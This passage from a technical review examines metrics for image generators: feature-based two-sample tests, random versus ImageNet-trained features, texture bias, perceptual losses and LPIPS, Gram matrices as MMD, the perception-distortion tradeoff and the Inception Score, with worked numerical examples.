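Before averaging, the figures at the position of the hand alone would have been 54% for the grid and 84% for the hand. So averaging favours small traces that repeat across the picture over a single glaring error. Neighbouring positions in a real network are correlated, so the effect is weaker than in this example.

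Most scores nevertheless use features from this point in the network. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) describes the standard FID as using the 2,048 outputs of Inception-v3's final average pooling.

Earlier layers keep local detail that later layers discard, including artefacts. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) leaves a pretrained network unchanged and searches for the intermediate layer that best exposes generated images. Sensitivity to artefacts helps with detecting fakes but is a drawback when ranking generators by how natural their images look.

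The class probabilities, one step later in the network, discard too much. When Xu and colleagues mixed DCGAN images into a set of real bedroom images, the two scores they computed from ResNet-34's class probabilities improved as the share of generated images rose. They attributed this to bedrooms not being among ImageNet's categories, and considered the convolutional features much more general.

### Pixel space and feature space compared

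Those bedrooms come from a larger study in which Xu and colleagues tested the measures themselves. They built pairs of image sets with known relationships, usually with 2,000 images in each set, and checked whether each measure responded as it should. The images came from LSUN's bedrooms and from CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The researchers ran each experiment five times, measuring distances in both pixel space and ResNet-34's feature space.

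Besides MMD and FID, they used two measures that depend directly on distances. The one-nearest-neighbour test classifies each image by giving it the label of the closest other image. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance the images of one set would have to move to turn that set into the other.

| Change to the second set | Score should | In pixel space | In feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
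| Rising share of DCGAN images | rise | Wasserstein distance barely moves; nearest-neighbour accuracy on real images falls | MMD, FID and nearest-neighbour accuracy rise |
| Mode collapse: up to 50 clusters of real images each replaced by the cluster's centre | rise | Wasserstein distance and nearest-neighbour accuracy on real images fall | all measures rise |
| Mode dropping: clusters removed and refilled from those that remain | rise | rises | rises |
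| Rising share of real images shifted by up to 4 pixels or rotated by up to 15 degrees | stay the same | rises | almost constant |

The last row shows the clearest gain from using the features. The shifted and rotated photographs were still good photographs, but in pixel space every measure scored them as coming from a different distribution. The angles were small, so the result is compatible with Zeiler and Fergus's finding that larger rotations affect the features.

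Pixel-space distances fail to detect mode collapse because a cluster's centre is the average of its members. For independent draws, the expected squared distance from a photograph to that average is half that between two photographs from the cluster. Replacing photographs with averages therefore brings the two sets closer together in pixel space, even though it removes variety.

The features avoid this trap, but possibly in part because a trained network responds strongly to blur. Averaging many photographs produces a blurred picture, so the rising scores may reflect blur as well as lost variety. The mode-dropping experiment doesn't have this problem because it used only real photographs.

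Xu and colleagues also compared four GANs on ResNet-34 features. Two sets of real images had an MMD of 0.019 and a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 49.9%. A DCGAN had an MMD of 0.205 and an accuracy of 82.5%. WGAN-GP, the best of the four by both measures, had 0.194 and 81.2%. For the DCGAN, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 75.9% on the real images and 89.2% on the generated ones. The image closest to a real photograph was fairly often a generated one, while generated images were mostly closest to each other. Xu and colleagues interpret this as mode collapse.

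Comparing images by their features also reduces the number of images needed. In feature space, MMD, FID and the nearest-neighbour test could distinguish DCGAN images from real ones with relatively few samples, but the Wasserstein distance could not with fewer than 1,000. Scoring 2,000 images took about eight seconds on one graphics card, mostly to compute the features.

### What random weights can do

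All of this could be due to training on ImageNet or the network's architecture. To separate the two, researchers use a network with the same layers but random weights.

Xu and colleagues repeated their tests of telling real from generated images using a ResNet-34 with random weights. MMD still worked, but the nearest-neighbour accuracy rose only slightly as the share of DCGAN images grew, and the Wasserstein distance varied widely from run to run. Scores based on class probabilities became meaningless, as expected for a network that has not been trained to classify images.

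In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) scored generators by *density*, which is high when generated images fall where real ones are densely packed, and *coverage*, the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. Both should be close to 1 for a perfect generator.

On faces from StyleGAN, a GAN with much more convincing output than DCGAN, the scores from a random VGG16 with 64 outputs closely followed those from an ImageNet-trained VGG16 as a setting that trades realism for variety was changed. Handwritten digits from a DCGAN looked good, but their density was 0.047 with the trained network and 0.491 with the random one. Generated spectrograms (pictures of sound) included the different spoken digits, but their coverage of recorded speech was only 0.020 with the trained network, against 0.653 with the random one.

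Naeem and colleagues conclude that random features are the better choice for data far from ImageNet. Their results fit this conclusion, but higher scores alone do not prove it, because a feature extractor that missed most differences would also give high scores to every generator, good or bad. The conclusion depends on their judgement that the digits were good and the speech varied.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2022) show more directly which differences each kind of network responds to. In *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, they altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs in four ways and computed the Fréchet distance between the originals and the altered copies. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each change. They rescaled the random network's values, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

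| Change to the photographs | Inception-v3, trained | Inception-v3, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 40.67 | 148.37 |
| Noise | 41.09 | 4.00 |
| Changed colour, brightness and contrast | 28.16 | 496.70 |
| 75% of images replaced from other datasets | 89.63 | 20.86 |

With trained weights, swapping in pictures of other things produced the highest value. With random weights, a change of colours produced the highest value, and swapping in pictures of other things came third, far behind. Three other random networks, two of them transformers (a design without the usual stack of convolutions), also gave their highest value to the colour change. When Lee and colleagues searched for the real faces closest to a generated face in a cap, trained Inception features returned adults wearing caps, while random features returned faces of similar colour and brightness.

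In the second row, the trained network gives the added noise as high a score as heavy blur, though Lee and colleagues argue that people hardly notice the noise. The random features were closer to human perception here.

They then examined generated faces from StyleGAN2, a successor of StyleGAN. They picked out 1,880 images with severe errors, such as unrecognisable faces, and 1,880 with acceptable faces surrounded by vivid colours. They swapped these into a set of 5,000 real photographs, ten at a time. The malformed faces raised the distance more when it was computed with trained features, while the vivid colours raised it more with random features. The setup may partly explain this result, because the researchers found the malformed faces using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and other trained networks may well pick out the same faces as odd.

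Lee and colleagues compared five pairs of generators using both random and trained networks, and in four pairs all the networks gave the better score to the same generator. In the fifth, BigGAN against the diffusion model ADM-U on ImageNet, BigGAN scored better with the random networks and ADM-U with the trained ones. The scores from random convolutional networks also vary with the draw of the weights, with a standard deviation of around half the mean, but the order of each pair was the same in all five draws.

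Without training, a convolutional network's features summarise local patterns, colour and brightness well enough to tell an early GAN's images from real ones or to track changes in that GAN. Training makes the features also respond to what the picture shows, including whether its parts make sense. Training on something other than ImageNet may do this too, since *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* reports that features transferred even from a distant task can be better than random ones.

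### Texture and shape

The features of ImageNet-trained networks might respond to an object's outline, its surface, or both. If they respond mainly to surfaces, a generator could score well by producing badly shaped cats with convincing fur.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in 16 categories that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape filled with an elephant's skin. They used a method that repaints one image in the style of another, then asked people and networks to name the category. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

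Local patches carry a lot of information about ImageNet's categories. Geirhos and colleagues cite BagNet-9, a ResNet-50 modified so that it never combines information across an area larger than 9 by 9 pixels. The correct category was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the normal ResNet-50. To keep a network from relying on local patches, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the ResNet-50 trained on the original images. The architecture was the same, so the bias came largely from the data.

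Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that shape information can be decoded from the hidden layers of networks that classify by texture. A two-sample test on hidden features can therefore, in principle, respond to a wrong shape that the classifier's decision would ignore. Hermann and colleagues also got networks to classify by shape more than half the time by using gentler cropping and simple changes to the training images, such as blur, noise and altered colours.

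Researchers still dispute whether ImageNet-trained networks are biased towards texture. Images whose shape and texture conflict show which cue a network follows, but not how much it relies on each in an ordinary photograph. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. It found no inherent texture bias, but a strong reliance on local shape.

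Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that earlier tests did not damage shape and texture equally. A method that scrambles shape may destroy more of what distinguishes a cat from a car. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and either blurred them to weaken texture or warped them to weaken shape. Using a fixed set of hand-designed features, they measured how much each change reduced the separation between categories, and compared blurring with warping only where the reductions were similar. In these comparisons, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

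The two sides disagree less about what this means for generated images. Blurring removes fine edges as well as surface texture, so Jiang and colleagues' result cannot fully separate "texture" from the "local shape" of the 2025 study. Both are properties of small regions, and neither study concludes that the networks rely mainly on an object's overall arrangement. A generator whose pictures have sharp, plausible parts in the wrong places may therefore be penalized less than one whose pictures are blurred but correctly composed. None of these experiments tested this on generated images, but it is consistent with averaging making isolated errors harder to detect.

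### Artefacts that survive in fixed features

The features may also keep too much. Training a simple classifier on the fixed features tests this directly, because the classifier can succeed only if the features differ between classes.

In *Deep Snow*, Ren, Ziemann and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN to add snow to satellite photographs, then passed real and generated images through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Distances between the two sets of features fell steadily over 200 passes through the data, and the pictures looked realistic. But at the end, a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, could still tell real from generated features well. Ren and colleagues had found faint grid patterns, mostly over water, and suggest that artefacts like these may explain the result.

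Their experiment matches the 2016 one, in which a neural network using ResNet-34 features never fell below 94.9%. In both cases, the features of an ImageNet network kept enough information for a good classifier to perform well.

Researchers now use these networks' features to detect generated images. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) freezes several ImageNet-trained networks and trains only a linear layer on their 512 to 2,048 features to tell AI art from human art. *Perceptual Classifiers* (2025) uses features from convolutional networks built to rate image quality, and detects images from generators that were not in its training data. Its detectors were less robust to JPEG compression than the best competing methods, which suggests that they rely partly on fine detail that compression tends to remove.

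Much recent work has moved to larger networks trained with captions or without labels. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained a linear layer on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested it on nine collections of images from the wild. The layer averaged 94.3% on fixed features from DINOv3, which was trained without captions, and 84.8% on those from PE, which was trained with them. *SSAFE* (2026) reports that a linear layer on PE features outperforms the best dedicated detectors when its training images are carefully chosen. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports that real photographs form a compact cluster in CLIP's features and most generated images lie outside it.

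These figures do not carry over directly to ImageNet networks. According to the 2026 study of DINOv3 and PE, such encoders may have seen generated images during training. ImageNet's training photographs date from 2012 or earlier, before modern generators existed, so a network trained on them could not have learned from generated images.

Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, expected that features built to recognise content would suppress the small irregularities that reveal a fake. Their control experiment only partly supports this. They trained one classifier on the images of a single generator and another on the DINOv2 features of those images, repeating this for many generators and four datasets.

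The feature-based classifiers caught 95% to 99% of the fakes from the generator they had trained on, so the features still contained the irregularities. They also caught 70% to 85% of the fakes from other generators trained on the same data, while the image-based classifiers caught at most 31% of those, and almost none on faces. The features had thus lost much of what was specific to each generator and kept something that many generators share. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (Pathak and Dufour, 2023) found the same artefacts recurring across independently trained GANs, so some shared traces are already in the images themselves.

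### How far the two conditions hold

A feature extractor has to discard differences that do not matter. ImageNet networks discard small shifts and rotations well but noise poorly, and artefacts remain in their features. The features still ranked the DCGANs in 2016 because the remaining traces do not affect every statistic equally.

Suppose a generator matches the real images in 511 of 512 independent features, each with variance 1, and an artefact shifts the last one by 2. A classifier that finds this feature is right 84% of the time. But the expected squared distance is 1,028 between a real and a generated image and 1,024 between two real ones, with a standard deviation of about 64, so a nearest-neighbour test would barely detect the artefact. The first condition therefore depends on the statistic as well as on the network, and a strong classifier is the statistic most likely to undo the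 benefit of the features.

The extractor also has to keep the differences that matter. The evidence that it does is stronger for what a picture contains than for how it is arranged. Trained features respond when clusters of images are missing, when foreign images are mixed in, and when faces are badly malformed. Random features respond much less to foreign images and malformed faces than to a change of colour. Trained features are least certain to register errors of composition, because the networks seem to rely mostly on local detail, and averaging across the image then dilutes a flaw that occurs in only one place.

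## Perceptual losses: the same features used to compare two images

Averaging a feature map over its positions discards an image's layout, but a comparison of two particular images can keep the whole map. A *perceptual loss* does this during training, measuring how far a network's output is from a target image by comparing their features instead of their pixels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab described their natural discriminator as similar to perceptual losses.

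### The feature loss

Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, trained some networks to enlarge small photographs (super-resolution) and others to repaint photographs in the style of a painting. Earlier networks that turned one picture into another usually learned from pixel differences.

Johnson and colleagues used two networks. The first transforms the image and learns during training. The second, the *loss network*, is a 16-layer VGG, pretrained on ImageNet and fixed. Each training step passes the output $\hat y$ and the target $y$ through the loss network and compares their feature maps at a chosen layer $j$:

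$$\ell_{feat}(\hat y, y) = \frac{1}{C_j H_j W_j}\,\lVert \phi_j(\hat y) - \phi_j(y) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi_j(y)$ contains $C_j$ maps, or channels, each with $H_j$ by $W_j$ positions. The training algorithm calculates how each output pixel affects the loss and adjusts the first network's weights to reduce it.

The choice of layer determines which differences the loss penalises. When Johnson and colleagues searched for an image that minimised the loss at an early layer, the result looked the same as the target. At higher layers, the result kept the target's content and overall arrangement but not its colour, texture or exact shape.

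For super-resolution, they trained one network to match features from a fairly early layer and a second, with the same design and data, to minimize pixel differences. The network trained on features drew sharper edges and finer details, such as eyelashes. The one trained on pixels scored better on the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), as expected, since PSNR is a rescaled pixel error.

The network trained on features also left a slight cross-hatch pattern, visible under magnification. Its enlarging layers have a kernel size of three and a stride of two, so their outputs overlap unevenly, which Odena and his co-authors linked to checkerboard patterns. But the twin has the same layers and produced fewer artefacts, so the feature loss must have contributed.

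Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, point out that for each natural image there are many unnatural ones with the same features, so a network trained only to match features can produce one of those. They added a GAN discriminator, which pushes the output towards realistic images, and a pixel loss to stabilise training.

### The style loss

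Repainting a photograph calls for a comparison that ignores position, because the brushstrokes of a painting should appear in the new picture but not in the same places. Johnson and colleagues took their style loss from *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015). It summarises each image by a *Gram matrix*, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions:

$$G_{c,c'} = \frac{1}{C H W} \sum_{h,w} \phi_{h,w,c}\; \phi_{h,w,c'}$$

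The style loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for stripes and one for red, and four positions, so that $CHW = 8$. The table compares three images, with both losses measured from image A.

| Image | Stripes at the four positions | Red at the four positions | Feature loss | Style loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: red stripes | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
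| B: red stripes, moved | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: stripes next to red | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

For A, the sum for stripes with stripes is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 2/8 = 0.25. Red with red and stripes with red give the same, so all four entries of the matrix are 0.25:

$$G_A = G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

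Image B has the same matrix as A because moving the stripes doesn't change the sums. In C, stripes and red never occur together, so two entries are 0 and the style loss is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. B and C have the same feature loss relative to A. Global average pooling, the step that produces ResNet-34's final features, would give all three images the same vector, (0.5, 0.5).

### Gram matrices and MMD

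The style loss is also a two-sample statistic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, proved that it equals a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), up to a constant factor. Each position in the feature map counts as one data point, a vector with one value per channel, and the kernel is a polynomial of degree two:

$$k(x,y) = (x^\top y)^2$$

The proof uses the fact that $(x^\top y)^2$ is the inner product of the matrices $xx^\top$ and $yy^\top$ (the sum of the products of their matching entries). MMD with this kernel therefore measures the distance between the average of $xx^\top$ over one image's positions and the average over the other's. Those averages are the Gram matrices, apart from the factor $1/C$.

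In the example, the similarity averaged over all pairs of positions is 1 within A, 0.5 within C and 0.5 between A and C. So MMD² = 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and dividing by $C^2 = 4$ gives 0.125, which matches the style loss.

The style loss compares Gram matrices, which contain only averages of products of two feature values, so it cannot detect some differences between images. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that the loss does not change if every feature in one image switches sign. This cannot happen with the layers Johnson and colleagues use, which output no negative values, but the loss still misses other differences. For a single channel, the values 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same mean square, so one strong response and a weak response everywhere give the same Gram matrix.

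Li and colleagues also tried other kernels. The linear kernel $x^\top y$ gave comparable pictures with less computation, but in the top layers it produced thicker strokes than the polynomial kernel, which gave finer textures. With a linear kernel, MMD² is the squared distance between the two images' average feature vectors, which global average pooling produces.

### What perceptual losses share with the natural discriminator

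In both methods, the weights of a fixed ImageNet network determine which differences count. Johnson and colleagues repainted a beach photograph in which the people stayed recognisable while the background was warped beyond recognition. In another of their pictures, a cat's face stayed recognisable but its body did not. They suggest that VGG has features selective for people and animals because these appear in its training data, so a network trained to preserve VGG's features preserves people and animals best.

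The methods differ mainly in what they compare. A perceptual loss needs a target for each output. In super-resolution, the target is the large photograph that was shrunk to make the input. A GAN makes images from noise, so its outputs have no counterparts among the real photographs. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore compared whole sets of images, using one feature vector per image. Li and colleagues instead used the positions within a single image as data points, so a 14 by 14 feature map provides 196 of them.

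The feature loss also compares the maps position by position, while the natural discriminator uses averages over all positions. A perceptual loss updates the network at every training step, whereas the natural discriminator scores a finished generator. However, a statistic on whole sets of images can also serve as a training loss.

### Do feature distances match human judgement?

Johnson and colleagues relied mainly on looking at the pictures. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements to test feature distances. They distorted a 64-by-64-pixel patch in two ways and asked people which version was closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts, compression and the output of 96 small neural networks trained to produce typical artefacts. Other patches came from real programs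 for super-resolution, video deblurring, frame interpolation and colourisation.

Five people judged each test example, and a distance measure's score was the share of them who agreed with its choice. If four people chose the left patch and one the right, a measure that chose the left scored 80%. A person who chose the left 80% of the time and the right 20%, like the group, would agree with the others only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time on average, so the human score is well below 100%.

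In a forced-choice test, participants can decide for themselves which kind of similarity to consider. As a check, Zhang and colleagues briefly showed other participants an original patch and a distorted one and asked whether the two were the same. The measures that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.928.

Their distance takes the feature maps of several layers. At each position it scales the vector of channel values to length 1, giving $a$ for one patch and $b$ for the other, and computes

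$$d = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \sum_{c} w_{l,c}^2 \,\big(a_{l,p,c} - b_{l,p,c}\big)^2$$

where layer $l$ has $N_l$ positions $p$, and $w_{l,c}$ is the weight of its channel $c$. With all weights equal to 1, the network is used exactly as it came from its original training. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the weights to the human judgements and called the result *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity* (LPIPS). The table gives the percentage agreement with people.

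| Measure | Artificial distortions | Real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Pixel distance | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM, a classic measure of local structure | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Filters from k-means clustering, no labels | 74.8 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| BiGAN, trained to generate images, no labels | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
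| VGG, trained on ImageNet labels | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet labels | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet with fitted weights (LPIPS) | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |

Pixel distance scores 10.7 points below human agreement. AlexNet's features close about half of that gap, and random weights close about a tenth. Training therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but it doesn't require ImageNet's labels, since BiGAN, which was trained without them, did almost as well as AlexNet.

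This partly supports the idea of a natural discriminator, because distances between the features of a network trained on photographs match human judgement better than distances between pixels do. The advantage did not hold for colourisation, where VGG scored 60.2% and pixel distance scored 63.5%. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that trained features respond less to changes of colour than to changes of content.

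Fitting the channel weights improved agreement with human judgements on real programs by 0.3 to 1.5 points. For AlexNet, it set 79.7% of the first layer's weights to zero but only 27.7% of the fifth layer's, so the fitted distance relies more on later layers. Adjusting the whole network to the human judgements raised AlexNet's agreement on artificial distortions to 80.6% but lowered it on real programs to 64.3%, below the original network's 65.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that direct training on a low-level perceptual task may transfer less well than features learned from a high-level one.

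### Learned perceptual distances in 2025 and 2026

LPIPS is still widely used. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) lists it alongside mean squared error as a standard way to measure how far a restored image is from the original.

LPIPS matches human ratings much better on older benchmarks than on newer ones. In *FoMo*, Lew, Jung and colleagues (2026) ranked distorted images by several distances and compared the rankings with human ratings. The AlexNet version of LPIPS, trained on the human judgements Zhang and colleagues collected, had a rank correlation of 0.952 on LIVE, a dataset of traditional distortions, but only 0.622 on PIPAL, a more recent dataset built for image restoration.

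Lew and colleagues then replaced the human judgements with labels from a diffusion model. They added a chosen amount of noise to an image, let the model remove it, and used the amount of noise as the distance between the original and the result. In a check with 28 participants, 90.2% of answers agreed with the order of these labels. With 480,000 such pairs as training data, the correlation on PIPAL changed as follows:

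| Network | Trained on Zhang and colleagues' judgements | Trained on diffusion labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (LPIPS) | 0.622 | 0.733 |
| VGG (LPIPS) | 0.634 | 0.683 |
| DINOv3 | 0.287 | 0.699 |
| DreamSim | 0.760 | 0.776 |

DreamSim is a distance trained on human judgements of synthetic images with larger changes of content. The other three networks were kept fixed, and only a small part on top of them was trained. DINOv3 is a far larger and newer network than AlexNet but did worse on PIPAL with either set of labels, so a stronger feature extractor does not automatically give a better perceptual distance.

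How the network was first trained also matters. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of one network, each with a different balance between naming the object in an image and modelling the images themselves. In all six comparisons with people, including on Zhang and colleagues' data, the best version combined both aims and was never the one trained only to classify, as ImageNet networks are.

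General-purpose models that process both images and text can now make these judgements too. *VLIC* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash can reproduce people's forced choices without training on them, and that an image compressor improves when it is trained with both such judgements and LPIPS.

A single distance cannot capture every kind of similarity. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether colour or shape matters. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) found that vision-language models fell short of human judgement even when the aspect to compare was specified.

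### From pairs of images to distributions

Restored images can each score well against their originals and still not look like photographs as a set. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) distinguishes *distortion*, the average distance between each restored image and its original, from *perceptual quality*, the distance between the distribution of restored images and that of natural ones. For example, a program that ignores its input and returns a random photograph has perfect perceptual quality but high distortion.

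Suppose a program has to restore two pixels that are equally likely to be black and white, (0, 1), or white and black, (1, 0), from a blurred copy that doesn't show which. It has three options:

- Always answering grey, (0.5, 0.5), gives a squared error of 0.5 every time, the lowest possible average. But grey never occurs among the originals, so a classifier would recognise every output.
- Choosing one of the two patterns at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. The outputs have exactly the same distribution as the originals.
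- Always answering (0, 1) also gives an average error of 1, but the outputs show only one of the two patterns.

In this example, matching the distribution doubles the squared error. Blau and Michaeli proved that it never has to cost more than that.

Now suppose the program minimises a feature loss, and the features detect a black-and-white edge but not which side is black. The distance between (0, 1) and (1, 0) is then 0, while grey is some distance from both, so the loss favours sharp patterns over grey, as Dosovitskiy and Brox wanted. But a program that always outputs (0, 1) also gets a feature loss of 0. The total variation distance between its outputs and the originals is 0.5, and the best classifier would be right 75% of the time when telling them apart.

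Blau and Michaeli proved that this is a general problem. When several programs tie for the lowest average distortion, at least one produces the wrong distribution. When there is a single best program, its distribution may be right for one task, but an arbitrarily small change to the task can make it wrong. They also plotted 16 super-resolution programs by distortion and by an automatic estimate of perceptual quality. None came close to being best at both, even when distortion was measured with VGG features. According to *Flow Map Denoisers*, researchers who restore images now usually report both kinds of number, such as LPIPS for distortion and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for the distribution.

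Good agreement with people on pairs of images also does not show that FID's features are suitable for judging sets. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) doubt that they are, partly because the known perceptual feature spaces are much larger. The five VGG layers in LPIPS produce about 6.1 million numbers for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each for a particular position. FID uses 2,048 numbers per image, each averaged over all positions, so two images can have the same numbers even when their features occur in different places or combinations, as with images A and C.

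FID could not simply switch to the larger space, because it compares means and covariances. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and researchers usually estimate it from 50,000 images. With 6.1 million features, it would have about 19 trillion. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest that how well a feature space reflects perception may conflict with how well a limited number of images can describe a distribution in it.

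Zhang and colleagues' participants always compared two versions of the same small patch, and the researchers kept the patches small to limit the influence of what the picture showed. A nearest-neighbour test or an MMD on sets of images depends on distances between pictures of different things, such as two different bedrooms, and the participants made no such comparisons.

*Gram-MMD* (2026) turns each image's Gram matrix into a vector and compares the two sets of vectors with MMD. This keeps information about which features occur together but not where, so it would separate images A and C. With $d$ channels the vector has $d(d+1)/2$ entries, so a layer with 256 channels gives 32,896 entries, about 16 times as many as FID uses.

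## The Inception Score: judging by class predictions

The *Inception Score* (IS) uses only the category probabilities that an ImageNet classifier outputs for the generated images. Unlike perceptual losses and two-sample tests, it needs no real images for comparison.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) proposed the Inception Score as an alternative to human judges in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. They had asked online workers to tell generated images from real ones, and found that the results varied with the setup of the task and the workers' motivation. Workers who received feedback on their mistakes became better at spotting flaws, which made the same generator look worse.

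### The formula

For each generated image $x$, the Inception network outputs a probability for every category $y$, written $p(y|x)$. Salimans and colleagues expected two things of a good generator. Each image should contain a recognisable object, so $p(y|x)$ should be concentrated on few categories. The images should also be varied, so the average prediction over all of them, $p(y)$, should be spread over many categories. The score combines the two:

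$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The exponential in the score only makes the values easier to compare. Salimans and colleagues advised using about 50,000 images, because part of the score measures variety.

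Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the formula is equivalent to

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

where $H$ is the *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one category has probability 1, and $\ln K$ when $K$ categories are equally likely. $H(y)$ is the entropy of the average prediction, and $H(y|x)$ is the average entropy of the predictions for single images. The score therefore lies between 1 and the number of categories, as *Poolformer* (2025) also proves, so the maximum for ImageNet is 1,000.

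If a classifier with ten categories assigns each image to one category with probability 1, and all ten categories come up equally often, then $p(y)$ is 0.1 for each category. The KL divergence for every image is $1 \times \ln(1/0.1) = \ln 10$, and the score is 10. If every image gets the same prediction, $p(y|x)$ equals $p(y)$, the divergence is 0, and the score is $e^0 = 1$.

| Predictions for the generated images | $H(y)$ | $H(y\|x)$ | Score |
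|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, all ten categories equally often | 2.30 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain, always the same category | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain, one image per category, each repeated thousands of times | 2.30 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain, only five categories, equally often | 1.61 | 0 | 5 |
| Split evenly between two categories, all ten equally often | 2.30 | 0.69 | 5 |
| 90% for one category, the rest spread over the other nine, all ten equally often | 2.30 | 0.54 | 5.8 |

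The generator with ten pictures gets the maximum score because the score measures variety between categories but not within them. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) note in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that a model producing a single image per ImageNet class can have a perfect score. The score alone cannot distinguish the two generators that score 5, although one leaves out half the categories and the other draws ambiguous pictures. In the last row, reducing the classifier's top probability from 100% to 90% lowers the score by almost half of the maximum.

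### The first comparison with people

Salimans and colleagues checked the score on CIFAR-10. They showed online workers a mixture of half real photographs and half images from their best GAN, and the workers sorted 78.7% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score, the workers' accuracy dropped to 71.4%, so the high-scoring images were somewhat harder to recognise as fake.

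They also scored several versions of their GAN, each with one technique removed. Real photographs scored highest, versions that had partly collapsed scored low, and the researchers thought the score correlated well with image quality. *BEGAN* (2017) lists scores of 11.24 for the real CIFAR-10 images and 4.36 for Salimans and colleagues' GAN trained without labels.

This evidence is fairly thin. Filtering by score tests whether the score can identify convincing single images from one generator, not whether it can rank generators or measure variety. The ranking of different versions relied on the researchers' own impressions. The workers were also less discerning than the researchers, who could sort more than 95% of the images correctly. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) later argued that the score mainly measures diversity. It found no evidence that a diverse set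 of images must also be a good one, but suggested that diversity and quality usually go together in practice.

Salimans and colleagues called the score a "rough guide" for models trained by some other criterion. They warned that optimising it directly would yield *adversarial examples*, images altered to produce a particular prediction without looking like the object. Barratt and Sharma demonstrated this by taking the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly adjusting the pixels of each image to raise the probability of a chosen category, working through all 1,000 categories in turn. The images looked no more natural but scored 900.15. Starting from random noise, the same procedure reached 986.10, when the highest scores in the literature were around 10.

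### What is missing without real images

The Inception Score, unlike a two-sample test, depends only on the generated images and the classifier. *APEX* (2026) lists this as a critical limitation, along with the evaluation's restriction to what the Inception network has learned.

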